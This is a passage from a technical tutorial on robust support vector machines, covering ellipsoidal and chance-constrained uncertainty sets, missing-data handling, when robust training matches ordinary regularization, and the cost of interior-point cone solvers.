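The entries of pᵢ and qᵢ are Lagrange multipliers for the pixels' upper and lower limits, respectively. In the example above, the first pixel has no room to rise, so the multiplier on its upper limit adds nothing to the deduction. Setting p = (3, 0) and q = (0, 0) makes the vector inside the norm (0, 4). The deduction is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which gives the correct robust margin of 0.2.

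Woolnough and colleagues treat a much wider family of sets, including intersections of balls with polyhedra. Their general version is a semidefinite program with a separate matrix variable for every training example. The cone constraints above are less computationally demanding, but they still make the problem large when there are many examples. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the vectors pᵢ and qᵢ have about 94 million entries in total, and a two-class problem has 60,000 cones instead of one.

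## How are the size and shape of the uncertainty set chosen?

A ball allows the same movement in every direction, but real errors are rarely so uniform. A blood-pressure reading may be off by ten units while the patient's recorded age is exact, and errors in neighbouring pixels are often correlated. An ellipsoid can match such errors because its axes can be longer in directions where the data are more uncertain. The modeller must still choose its shape and size, and that choice determines the trained classifier's robustness guarantee.

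### Ellipsoids as balls in rescaled coordinates

Let x̄ be the recorded input and let Σ be the covariance matrix of its error, with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. (In this section Σ always stands for such a matrix, never for a sum.) An ellipsoid of size κ around x̄ consists of the points

x = x̄ + Σ^(1/2)v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ κ,

where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. In the coordinates v, this set is an ordinary ℓ2 ball of radius κ. The perturbation changes w·x by w·(Σ^(1/2)v) = (Σ^(1/2)w)·v, so the dual-norm argument applies with Σ^(1/2)w in place of w. The robust margin is

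y(w·x̄ + b) − κ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖₂.

If all feature errors are independent with the same standard deviation σ, this is the formula for a ball of radius ρ = κσ.

Take w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the input (1, 0.5) with label +1, which has margin 5. Suppose the errors are independent, with standard deviations 0.5 and 0.2. Then Σ^(1/2)w = (1.5, 0.8), which has length 1.7, and for κ = 1 the robust margin is 3.3. The worst perturbation is about (−0.44, −0.09). It mainly changes the first feature, even though the second has the larger weight, because the first is less certain.

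When each example has its own covariance Σᵢ, the robust SVM constraint becomes

yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) − κᵢ‖Σᵢ^(1/2)w‖₂ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

The norm now differs between examples, so each uncertain example adds its own cone and the program takes more computation to solve. With K classes, the formulation of Shivaswamy and colleagues has K − 1 cones per example. For ten digits, that is nine cones per image, compared with 45 in total when the sets are ℓ2 balls.

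A factor L with Σ = LLᵀ can replace the symmetric square root Σ^{1/2}. Woolnough and colleagues use ‖Lᵀw‖₂, which equals ‖Σ^{1/2}w‖₂ because both squared norms are wᵀΣw. L can be triangular, which takes less computation than the symmetric square root.

### From a probability to a cone

Shivaswamy and colleagues derived the size κ from a probability. They treated each input as a random variable with mean x̄ᵢ and covariance Σᵢ and required

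P( yᵢ(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ ) ≥ η.

This is a chance constraint, which may fail with probability up to 1 − η. Its margin is a single random number with mean m̄ = yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) and standard deviation s = ‖Σᵢ^(1/2)w‖₂, the same norm as in the ellipsoid's robust margin.

If the input is Gaussian, so is the margin, because it is a linear function of the input. A Gaussian variable falls below m̄ − Φ⁻¹(η)s with probability 1 − η, where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The chance constraint is therefore equivalent to the cone constraint with κ = Φ⁻¹(η).

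If only the mean and covariance are known, the constraint has to hold for every distribution that has them. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality covers this case:

P( margin ≤ m̄ − ks ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²) for every k > 0.

To prove it, let D be the shortfall m̄ − margin, which has mean 0 and variance s². For any c > 0, a shortfall of at least ks implies (D + c)² ≥ (ks + c)². The average of (D + c)² is s² + c², so Markov's inequality limits the probability to (s² + c²)/(ks + c)². The choice c = s/k turns this into 1/(1 + k²). Setting the bound equal to 1 − η gives

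κ = √(η/(1 − η)).

A smaller κ would not give the required guarantee for every distribution with the given mean and variance. For example, a margin that lies ks below its mean with probability 1/(1 + k²), and s/k above it otherwise, has that mean and variance and attains the bound. The table shows how much larger κ must be without the Gaussian assumption.

| η | κ for Gaussian noise | κ from mean and covariance only | Ratio |
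|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 3.00 | 2.34 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 4.36 | 2.65 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 9.95 | 4.28 |

In the example above, with η = 0.9, the Gaussian version deducts 2.18 from the margin of 5 and leaves 2.82. The other version deducts 5.1 and leaves −0.1, so the example no longer counts as safe. Both results are correct, because the probability of misclassification is 0.16 percent for Gaussian noise but can reach 10.4 percent for other noise with the same covariance.

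At η = 0.5, the Gaussian version is the ordinary SVM trained on the means. Below 0.5, κ is negative, so greater uncertainty loosens the margin constraint, and the problem becomes nonconvex. Shivaswamy and colleagues identified this case with the optimistic SVM of Bi and Zhang.

The ellipsoid doesn't have to contain a share η of the noise for the constraint to hold with probability η. In two dimensions, the ellipse with κ = 1.28 contains only 56 percent of a Gaussian distribution, yet the constraint holds with probability 90 percent, because most of the points outside the ellipse don't lie in the harmful direction. An ellipsoid that contains 90 percent of the noise needs κ = 2.15 in two dimensions and about 28.9 in 784. Choosing κ this way imposes much more robustness than the chance constraint requires.

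### Records with missing values

Missing data supply a natural covariance for each example, and they were the main application of the 2006 paper. The usual remedy, imputation, fills each gap with an estimate and then treats the estimate as a measurement. Shivaswamy and colleagues kept track of its uncertainty:

1. Estimate the mean μ and covariance Σ of each class by expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between filling the gaps and re-estimating μ and Σ.
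2. Split the features of an incomplete record into available ones (a) and missing ones (m), and fill the gaps with μₘ + ΣₘₐΣₐₐ⁻¹(xₐ − μₐ), the expected values given the available features.
3. Give the missing features the covariance Σₘₘ − ΣₘₐΣₐₐ⁻¹Σₐₘ, and the available features a covariance of zero.
4. Train with an ordinary linear constraint for each complete record and a cone constraint for each incomplete one.

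Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If the first is 1 and the second is missing, the second's filled-in value is 0.8 and its remaining variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The ellipsoid is a line segment, and the deduction from the margin is 0.6κ|w₂|. Training can reduce this deduction by giving the second feature less weight.

A new record has no label, so at test time the method fills in the record's missing values twice, once with the statistics of each class. It keeps the version whose score is more standard deviations from the boundary.

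The baseline in the experiments was an SVM trained on the imputed records. The first experiment's task was to tell threes from eights in a public set of scanned digits. The researchers deleted 75 percent of the pixels from half of the training images and from every test image, and averaged the results over ten random repetitions. The robust classifier had lower actual, expected and worst-case error than the SVM. The actual error is the usual share of wrong labels. The expected error is the share of each test ellipsoid's volume on the wrong side of the boundary, and the worst-case error counts a test record as wrong if any part of its ellipsoid is on that side.

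Three smaller datasets (Heart, Ionosphere and Sonar) were missing half of the feature values in every test record and in either 50 or 90 percent of the training records. With a suitable κ, the robust classifier's actual error was very close to that of an SVM trained and tested on complete data.

The paper plots these error rates as curves over κ, so picking the best point on each curve relies on hindsight. The test sets were also small. Heart has 270 records, and each run tested on a tenth of them, so a single record changed a run's error rate by 3.7 percentage points. The curves for these three datasets stop at κ of about 1.4, which corresponds to η = 0.92 for Gaussian noise but only 0.66 without the Gaussian assumption. The worst-case results are the least surprising, since the robust problem penalizes nearly the same quantity during training.

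In an earlier paper that used only the Gaussian κ, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found more modest benefits on Heart, Ionosphere and Pima, a diabetes dataset with 768 records. The robust classifier had only marginally lower worst-case error when half of the records were incomplete, but significantly lower when 90 percent were. Its ordinary error did not rise as η increased. They concluded that imputation performs about as well when few values are missing.

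### Tighter cones from known ranges

The distribution that forces κ up to 3 at η = 0.9 puts a tenth of its probability exactly three standard deviations below the mean. Such noise is implausible when the margin's error is a sum of many small, independent contributions. Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues (2010) used this fact to obtain smaller ellipsoids in *Chance constrained uncertain classification via robust optimization*. The exact chance constraint is intractable, so they replaced it with a stricter one that a solver can handle. They assumed that the features vary independently, each with a known range and known bounds on its mean and variance.

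In the simplest case, the error δⱼ of feature j has mean zero and lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Let H be the total harm, the amount by which the errors lower the margin. Bernstein's method starts from

P(H ≥ a) ≤ e^(−τa) · E[e^(τH)] for every τ > 0.

Because the errors are independent, the expectation is a product with one factor per feature. Each factor is at most exp(τ²wⱼ²νⱼ²/2), where the number νⱼ follows from the range and variance of the feature and never exceeds rⱼ. Let N be the diagonal matrix with entries νⱼ. The best choice of τ then gives P(H ≥ a) ≤ exp(−a²/(2‖Nw‖₂²)). Setting this equal to 1 − η yields the constraint

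y(w·x̄ + b) − √(2 ln(1/(1 − η))) ‖Nw‖₂ ≥ 1 − ξ.

This is again a second-order cone constraint, and the main result is that every solution of the resulting SOCP satisfies the original chance constraints.

How much this saves depends on the information available. If every feature's variance is rⱼ²/3, as for a uniform distribution, the smallest valid νⱼ is about 0.64rⱼ, or 1.10 standard deviations. At η = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the total deduction is then 2.36, 2.70 and 3.34 standard deviations of the margin, compared with 3, 4.36 and 9.95 from the Chebyshev inequality. If only the range is known, νⱼ must equal rⱼ, and the deduction at η = 0.9 rises to 3.72 standard deviations, which is worse than Chebyshev's. The gain also depends on the features being independent, which neighbouring pixels usually are not. The Chebyshev version does not need independence.

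For sets with no convenient formula, Shivaswamy and colleagues suggested sampling N points from the set and imposing one linear constraint per point. They cited a theorem of Calafiore and Campi, by which

N ≥ 2[(d/ε) ln(1/ε) + (1/ε) ln(1/β) + d]

points are enough, with confidence 1 − β, to limit the probability of violation to ε. For d = 784 unknowns, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this comes to nearly 96,000 points for one uncertain example.

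### Noise, threat models and cross-validation

If the perturbations are measurement errors, the covariance can be estimated from repeated measurements, and the chosen η then determines κ. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to each training example separately. With 1,000 uncertain examples, no slack and η = 0.95, up to 50 on average may still fall short of their required margin. The guarantee also depends on a correct covariance, which in practice may be a guess. *Tight Bound for Sum of Heterogeneous Random Variables*, a 2022 paper that tested a chance-constrained SVM on 683 breast-cancer samples, used one-tenth of the standard deviation of the training points in each class. The classifier's average accuracy was above 96 percent, but with a covariance chosen this way, η cannot be read literally as a probability of measurement error.

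Other data recorded with each case can improve the estimate. *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (2025) tested this on a shortest-path problem with a 5 percent probability of violation. When the noise level fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the average radius of one type of learned set fell from 2.89 to 1.00, while the classical ellipsoid's average radius stayed at about 2.43.

In security, the radius and shape of the set come from a threat model, which describes what an attacker can change. If an attacker can move feature j by at most rⱼ, the deduction from the margin is r₁|w₁| + … + r_d|w_d|, with rⱼ = 0 for any feature the attacker can't change. If the margin is still positive after this deduction, no perturbation in the set can change the predicted class, whatever the probabilities of the perturbations. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations even slightly outside the set. Training imposes the margin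 condition only on the training inputs, and slack allows violations even there, so each new input needs its own check.

It is hard to know how large a perturbation an attacker can make. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) observed that researchers had chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset, and proposed choosing the size at which attacks remove a fixed share of the classifier's accuracy. If attacks lower accuracy from 95 to 76 percent, for instance, that share is 20 percent. This makes datasets easier to compare, but the radius depends on how fragile the classifier is rather than on what an attacker can do. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) instead trains neural networks on a distribution of radii. For a linear classifier, averaging the worst-case hinge loss over several radii keeps the problem convex, and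 with ℓ2 balls one shared second-order cone constraint is still enough.

The training data limit how large the radius ρ can be. If two examples with different labels are less than 2ρ apart, their balls overlap, and no classifier can correctly classify every point in both. A hard-margin robust SVM with ℓ2 balls has a solution only if ρ is smaller than the distance from the ordinary SVM's boundary to the nearest example. When the radii differ between examples, *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (2020) uses an SOCP to compute a size below which a solution is guaranteed.

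Cross-validation, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest for the robust SVM, trains with several values of ρ and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. This supports a claim about accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The classifier's robust margins are still valid, but the selected ρ may be unrelated to any real attack or measurement error, and may even be zero if robustness doesn't help on unperturbed inputs. Tuning for robust accuracy instead requires a radius at which to measure it, which has to come from a threat model.

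For linear regression, formulas can replace the search. Adversarial training sets all the weights to zero once ρ reaches a threshold that depends on the inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues simulate outputs that are pure noise and set ρ high enough to give zero weights in about 95 percent of the simulations. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) tested a similar rule for ℓ∞ perturbations on the MAGIC dataset. The rule performed about as well as the Lasso (regression with an ℓ1 penalty) with its penalty strength chosen by five-fold cross-validation. However, the experiment used a multiplier of 0.5, found by trial, because the theoretical value of 3 had proved too conservative. These rules are meant to prevent fitting noise in the outputs rather than to resist changes to the inputs.

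### Why a radius fitted to noise does not stop an adversary

Suppose independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 affects each of an image's 784 pixels. The noise vector is about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 long, but only its component along w can change the label, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.1. An image 0.128 from the boundary therefore keeps its label with 90 percent probability. An adversary can change the same image's label with a perturbation slightly longer than 0.128, which is less than a twentieth the length of the noise vector.

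The cone constraint with κ = 1.28 protects against every perturbation up to length 0.128, including deliberate ones. κ must be 28 to protect against an adversary whose perturbations can be as long as the noise. For Gaussian noise, this corresponds to a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁷², far lower than anyone would request in a chance constraint. With the Chebyshev formula, the same κ corresponds to η = 784/785, or 99.87 percent.

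Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers in general, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as an adversarial one to change the label. An adversary restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted adversary does. If m is 1 percent of d, the perturbation has to be only about ten times as long, which may still be imperceptible in an image. The constants matter when the permitted failure probability is small. In an example with 2,500 features and a failure probability of 1 percent, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that the classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as an adversarial perturbation, whereas √d is 50.

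Robustness to noise can also reduce accuracy much less. For linear regression with Gaussian features, Robey proved that the loss of accuracy vanishes as the dimension grows if the model must withstand all but a fixed fraction of perturbations, but not if it must withstand every one.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) showed that, for Gaussian noise with any covariance Σ scaled so that the variances add up to 1, the ratio of the random to the adversarial perturbation size needed to change the classifier's output is ‖w‖₂/‖Σ^(1/2)w‖₂, up to constants. This ratio is √d when the noise is equal in all directions and falls to 1 when all the noise lies along w. An ellipsoid fitted to the noise therefore protects well against an adversary only if the noise acts along w. Training tends to turn w away from the noise, because the penalty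 κ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖₂ is smallest when the weights favour the features with the least noise. In the missing-data method, for example, a feature that is present in every record carries no robustness penalty, so the classifier is no better protected against an adversary who alters that feature than an ordinary SVM.

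## When is robust training the same as ordinary regularization?

Regularization adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss to limit overfitting. In the SVM the penalty is ½‖w‖₂², and a smaller C gives it more influence. Robust training also discourages large weights, because it subtracts ρ‖w‖∗ from every margin. In some cases the two methods produce exactly the same classifiers, so an ordinary SVM solver can replace the cone program. This depends on whether the examples share one perturbation budget or each have their own, which norm measures the perturbations, and whether all the radii are equal.

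### One budget for all the examples

Suppose an adversary may perturb every training example, but the sizes of the perturbations must add up to at most B:

‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ B.

Write mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) for the ordinary margin of example i. Xu and colleagues proved that if no linear classifier separates the two classes, then for every w and b

max Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) = Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + B‖w‖∗.

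The left side is the worst total hinge loss the adversary can cause, and the right side is the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights.

The proof has two steps. First, the adversary can't raise the total loss above the right side. If it perturbs example i by an amount aᵢ, that example's margin falls by at most aᵢ‖w‖∗, so its hinge loss rises by at most aᵢ‖w‖∗. The amounts add up to at most B, so the total loss rises by at most B‖w‖∗. Second, the adversary can reach this limit. Since the classes are not separable, some example has a margin of zero or less. Its hinge loss is already positive, so any further fall in the margin raises the loss by the same amount. Perturbing only that example, by the full amount B, can therefore raise the total loss by exactly B‖w‖∗.

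For a particular classifier, the formula is exact if at least one example has a margin of at most 1. Non-separability is needed only to guarantee that every classifier has such an example. If all the margins exceed 1, the adversary must reduce a margin to 1 before causing any loss, so the formula overestimates the worst-case loss. For example, with a smallest margin of 3 and B‖w‖∗ = 2.5, the worst-case loss is 0.5, but the formula gives 2.5. Xu and colleagues extended the theorem to kernel classifiers, which are linear in a transformed feature space, provided that the data are not separable in that space. With a Gaussian kernel the data are always separable, so the formula is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

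The theorem yields a penalty on ‖w‖₂ when the perturbations are Euclidean, whereas the SVM penalizes ½‖w‖₂². This difference affects only the value of C. At a solution with nonzero weights, the slope of B‖w‖₂ is B along w, and the slope of ‖w‖₂²/(2C) is ‖w‖₂/C. The two are equal when

C = ‖w‖₂/B,

and the ordinary SVM with this C has the same solution. A larger budget also shrinks the weights, so it corresponds to a smaller C for both reasons.

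Xu and colleagues used the theorem to explain why regularized classifiers do well on new data. They treated each test example as a perturbed copy of a nearby training example with the same label. As the training set grows, almost every test example can be paired with a training example within any fixed distance, and the penalty then bounds the extra loss. The theorem also suggests how to choose the penalty without cross-validation. If the total disturbance is random with a known mean, using that mean as B minimizes the expected worst-case loss.

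### A separate ball for each example

The robust SVM gives each example its own ball, so the adversary can move all of them by ρ at once. The worst-case loss is then

Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + ρ‖w‖∗),

with the norm inside each hinge. An example whose margin is at least 1 + ρ‖w‖∗ contributes nothing, whereas a penalty outside the sum applies regardless of the margins.

For non-separable data, two shared budgets bracket this loss. Any perturbation within a shared budget of ρ also respects the separate balls, and any perturbation within the separate balls respects a shared budget of nρ. Therefore

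Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + ρ‖w‖∗ ≤ Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + ρ‖w‖∗) ≤ Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + nρ‖w‖∗.

With 1,000 examples, the penalties on the two sides differ by a factor of 1,000. Three examples with ρ‖w‖∗ = 0.5 show where the losses come from.

| Ordinary margin | Ordinary hinge loss | Worst case in its own ball | Ordinary loss plus ρ‖w‖∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
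| Total | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The loss under the shared budget of 3ρ is 0.7 higher than the separate-ball loss, and the whole difference comes from the two examples with margins above 1. The loss can reach 3 under the shared budget because the adversary can use the entire budget on the misclassified example. The two forms agree only when every margin is at most 1 or the weights are zero.

Xu and colleagues considered separate balls too conservative. To cover every perturbation that a shared budget B allows, each ball needs radius B, so the perturbations can total nB. This objection is reasonable when the perturbations are measurement noise, which is unlikely to push every example in its worst direction at once. It is weaker when they come from an attacker, because changing one input does not usually limit how far the attacker can change the next.

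Goodfellow and colleagues described the same difference for logistic regression under ℓ∞ perturbations. Adversarial training puts ρ‖w‖₁ inside the loss, while ℓ1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ outside it. Weight decay therefore keeps penalizing a model that already has good margins, and they expected it to overestimate the effect of perturbations even more in deep networks. On MNIST, they got good results from adversarial training with perturbations of radius 0.25. When they applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left training error above 5 percent. Smaller coefficients let the network train but had no regularization benefit.

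*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) objected that the penalty inside the loss fades only late in training. Early on, the model fits the data poorly, so its loss is in the nearly linear range, where a penalty inside the loss has almost the same effect as one added outside it. The slope of the logistic loss supports both claims, since a small inner penalty raises the loss by about 95 percent of the penalty's size at a margin of −3 but only about 5 percent at a margin of 3.

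### Wasserstein balls

Distributionally robust training lets the adversary change the distribution of the data instead of individual examples. The training set defines a distribution with probability 1/n on each of its n examples. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. A Wasserstein ball of size ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the training distribution, and training minimizes the highest expected loss over the distributions in that ball.

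*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) proved that for the hinge and logistic losses, this highest expected loss equals

(1/n) Σ L(mᵢ) + ε‖w‖∗,

where L is the loss as a function of the margin. The result requires that inputs can move anywhere in space and that labels cannot change. With B = nε, the penalty is the same as in the shared-budget theorem, after division by n. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a tutorial, accordingly identifies the regularization weight with the size of the ball.

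Separability no longer matters, because the adversary can move part of an example's mass and leave the rest in place. Suppose there are 100 examples, ε = 0.1, ‖w‖∗ = 1 and all margins are 3. The adversary can move one percent of one example's mass, or 0.0001 of the total, 1,000 units in the worst direction. The average distance is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, which is allowed. That piece's margin falls to −997, so the expected hinge loss is 0.0001 × 998 = 0.0998. Moving a smaller piece farther brings the loss as close as desired to 0.1, the value of the penalty.

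This adversary is very different from one that makes small changes to images. Two images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so a move of 1,000 is impossible. When the inputs are bounded like this, the penalty is only an upper bound on the worst case. If no mass can move farther than ρ, the worst case is again given by a separate ball around each example, and the norm is again inside the loss.

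For the logistic loss, the penalty also overestimates the damage an adversary can do with a shared budget if it must move whole examples. The slope of this loss approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a finite move always raises the loss by less than it lowers the margin. If the adversary can split examples, this gap shrinks toward zero as it moves a smaller and smaller fraction of an example's mass farther and farther.

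Changing the cost of moving probability mass changes the regularizer. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* also lets the adversary flip labels at a finite cost. The training problem stays convex but gains a constraint for each example's flipped label. Ordinary regularization corresponds to an infinite cost for flipping labels, so it treats every recorded label as correct. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) instead forbids movements that would change the scores given by known weight vectors. The penalty is then the distance from w to the nearest combination of those vectors, so it applies only to departures from prior knowledge.

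### One common ℓ2 radius

Separate balls put the norm inside each hinge, but this does not always lead to a new classifier. Consider separable data and a common ℓ2 radius ρ smaller than γ, the distance from the ordinary SVM's boundary to its nearest example. The hard-margin robust SVM requires

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ρ‖w‖₂ ≥ 1 for every i.

Write w = τu and b = τβ, where u has length 1 and gives the direction of the weights. The constraints become τ(yᵢ(u·xᵢ + β) − ρ) ≥ 1. If g(u, β) is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, the smallest possible length is

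τ = 1/(g(u, β) − ρ).

Minimizing the length means maximizing g(u, β) − ρ. Since ρ is the same for every boundary, this is equivalent to maximizing g(u, β), as the ordinary SVM does, so both methods choose the same boundary. The robust weights are γ/(γ − ρ) times as long as the SVM's, but this doesn't change the predicted labels. This agrees with the observation in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) that the most robust linear separator is the one with the largest margin. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training by gradient descent approaches the same direction.

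For example, suppose the training points are x₁ = (1/2, 1/4) and x₂ = (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, and the classifier has no offset b. The ordinary hard-margin SVM has weights (1.6, 0.8), in the direction (2, 1)/√5, and the nearer point, x₁, is about 0.56 from the boundary. For ℓ2 balls of radius 1/4, the robust weights are about (2.89, 1.45), which have the same direction.

With slack, robustness can change the boundary for a given C, but the ordinary SVM reaches the same boundary with a different C. Let w and b solve the soft-margin robust SVM, and let s = 1 + ρ‖w‖₂. The worst-case loss of example i is max(0, s − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)). Dividing w and b by s leaves the boundary in place and turns this loss into s times an ordinary hinge loss. The rescaled classifier has the best possible trade-off between weight length and total hinge loss. If another classifier improved one without worsening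 the other, multiplying its weights and offset by s would give a better solution to the robust problem than w and b. Both quantities are convex, and the ordinary SVM finds every such trade-off with nonzero weights for some value of C.

The dual problem gives this value directly. With v = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ as before, the matching parameter is

C′ = C‖w‖₂ / (‖v‖₂(1 + ρ‖w‖₂)).

For the two points with C = 2 and no perturbations, the ordinary soft-margin SVM has weights (1.25, 0.75). With perturbations in ℓ2 balls of radius 1/4, the weights become (1.2, 0.9), which point in a different direction. The formula gives C′ ≈ 0.87, and the ordinary SVM with C = C′ has weights of about (0.87, 0.65), in the same direction as (1.2, 0.9).

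Increasing a common ℓ2 radius therefore moves the boundary in the same way as lowering C. To find the best boundary for such a radius, one can train ordinary SVMs for a range of C instead of solving a cone program, and measure their robust accuracy exactly by counting the held-out examples that are on the correct side and more than ρ from the boundary. The cone program is still useful for minimizing the worst-case loss for a chosen C and ρ without a search.

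### Enlarging the uncertainty on the Wine Quality data

The exact match holds only for the ball and the penalty, but robust training with other uncertainty sets may still resemble regularization. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, tested an SVM with an uncertainty set that keeps every feature positive. They multiply each feature by a factor z and measure the change by z − ln z − 1, which is 0 at z = 1, 0.19 when the feature halves and 0.31 when it doubles, and grows without limit as z approaches 0. A parameter τ limits the overall change to each example.

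One experiment used 100 samples from the Wine Quality dataset, 50 for training and 50 for testing. The training objective omitted the penalty ½‖w‖₂², so only the uncertainty set regularized the classifier. As τ increased, the optimal value and test accuracy behaved much as they did for the ordinary SVM when C decreased.

The evidence is modest because the test set has 50 samples, so each one accounts for 2 percentage points of accuracy. The comparison also covers accuracy curves rather than decision boundaries, and two classifiers with the same accuracy can withstand different perturbations.

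Without a penalty, training on separable data may also fail to find the boundary with the widest gap. If one boundary separates the uncertainty sets without touching any of them, infinitely many others do too, and all of them reach zero loss once their weights are large enough. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) also omits the penalty, on the grounds that robustness already regularizes. The shared-budget theorem supports this argument for non-separable data, but it does not cover separate uncertainty sets for each example, which both papers use.

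### What tuning C cannot reproduce

The two points x₁ and x₂ also show how robust training can lead to a new boundary. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, used them with ℓ∞ balls of radius 1/4. The constraint for x₁ is then

½w₁ + ¼w₂ − ¼(|w₁| + |w₂|) ≥ 1.

When both weights are nonnegative, w₂ cancels and the constraint for x₁ becomes ¼w₁ ≥ 1. The adversary can reduce the second coordinate of x₁ from 1/4 to 0, so a positive w₂ lengthens the weight vector without helping to satisfy the constraint. A negative w₂ makes the constraint harder to satisfy. The shortest solution is therefore (4, 0), which also satisfies the constraint for x₂, and the direction of the weight vector changes from (2, 1)/√5 to (1, 0).

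Unequal radii can change the direction even with ℓ2 balls. Suppose x₁ is known exactly and x₂ has a ball of radius 1/4. The point x₂ is farther from the original boundary than x₁ is, but part of its ball is closer. The best direction now points straight at x₂.

| Uncertainty | Hard-margin weights | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.8) | (2, 1)/√5 |
| ℓ2 balls of radius 1/4 around both points | (2.89, 1.45) | (2, 1)/√5 |
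| ℓ∞ balls of radius 1/4 around both points | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| ℓ2 ball of radius 1/4 around x₂ only | (1.55, 1.55) | (1, 1)/√2 |

The ordinary SVM does not produce either of the last two directions for any value of C. Its weight vector is α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, with both multipliers between 0 and C. Both components of this vector are positive, so x₁ always has the smaller margin and its multiplier is at least as large as that of x₂. The ratio w₂/w₁ is therefore between 1/2 and 3/4, whereas the required ratio is 0 for the ℓ∞ balls and 1 for the single ℓ2 ball.

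In this example the practical gain from the ℓ∞ version is small. The ordinary SVM already classifies both points correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 5/12, well above the radius of 1/4 used in training. The robust SVM raises that limit to 1/2.

The scaling argument for ℓ2 balls works for balls in any norm if the SVM penalizes the dual norm. An SVM that penalizes ‖w‖₁ therefore finds the same boundaries as its robust version with a common ℓ∞ radius. For the two points, minimizing ‖w‖₁ gives the weights (2, 0) without any perturbations in the problem. If all examples share one ellipsoid, one can rescale the features so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball, then train an ordinary SVM in the new coordinates. Xu and colleagues interpreted the common practice of normalizing features as a correction for noise that is larger in some directions than in others.

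The argument also depends on the hinge loss, because dividing the weights by s turns one hinge into a multiple of another. The logistic loss lacks this property, so robust logistic regression with a common ℓ2 radius can produce boundaries that ordinary logistic regression does not produce at any penalty strength.

For the hinge loss, the case for a second-order cone program is strongest when uncertainty differs between examples, as when records have different missing values or measurements come from instruments of different precision. A single C or a single rescaling of the features applies to all examples alike, so neither can keep the boundary farther from the uncertain examples than from the exact ones.

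## What does the cone program cost in a general-purpose solver?

The time and memory needed to solve the cone program depend mainly on whether the examples can share one cone. If they can, training takes little more work than training an ordinary SVM in the same solver. If each example needs its own cone, dense covariance matrices may not fit in memory. This applies to general-purpose solvers, which accept any problem in a standard conic form and do not exploit the fact that it comes from a classifier.

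### One interior-point iteration

An interior-point method keeps every trial solution strictly inside the constraints by means of a barrier, a function that grows without limit towards the boundary. For a linear constraint with room s to spare, the barrier is −log s. For the cone ‖u‖₂ ≤ t, Lobo and colleagues use

φ(u, t) = −log(t² − ‖u‖₂²).

The method minimizes τ times the objective plus all the barriers, and raises τ step by step. As τ grows, the minimizer moves along a curve called the central path, which ends at the optimum. For example, the smallest t with ‖(3, 4)‖₂ ≤ t is 5. Minimizing τt − log(t² − 25) gives t = 1/τ + √(25 + 1/τ²), which is about 6.10 for τ = 1, 5.10 for τ = 10 and 5.01 for τ = 100.

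Each increase in τ requires a Newton step, which replaces the function by a quadratic approximation and jumps to the minimum of that approximation. The jump is reliable only if the new minimizer is close, and this limits how fast τ can grow. Let c be the slope of the linear objective, g the gradient of the barriers and H their matrix of second derivatives. At the minimizer for the current τ, τc + g = 0. Multiplying τ by 1 + θ changes the total gradient from zero to θτc = −θg. Newton's method measures the size of this gradient by

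θ √(gᵀH⁻¹g) ≤ θ√ν,

where ν is the degree of the barrier. Each linear constraint adds 1 to ν, and each second-order cone adds 2, whatever its dimension. The safe increase θ is therefore a fixed fraction of 1/√ν. Since the objective on the central path is within ν/τ of the optimum, about √ν steps reduce the error by a constant factor, and an accuracy of ε takes on the order of √ν log(1/ε) steps.

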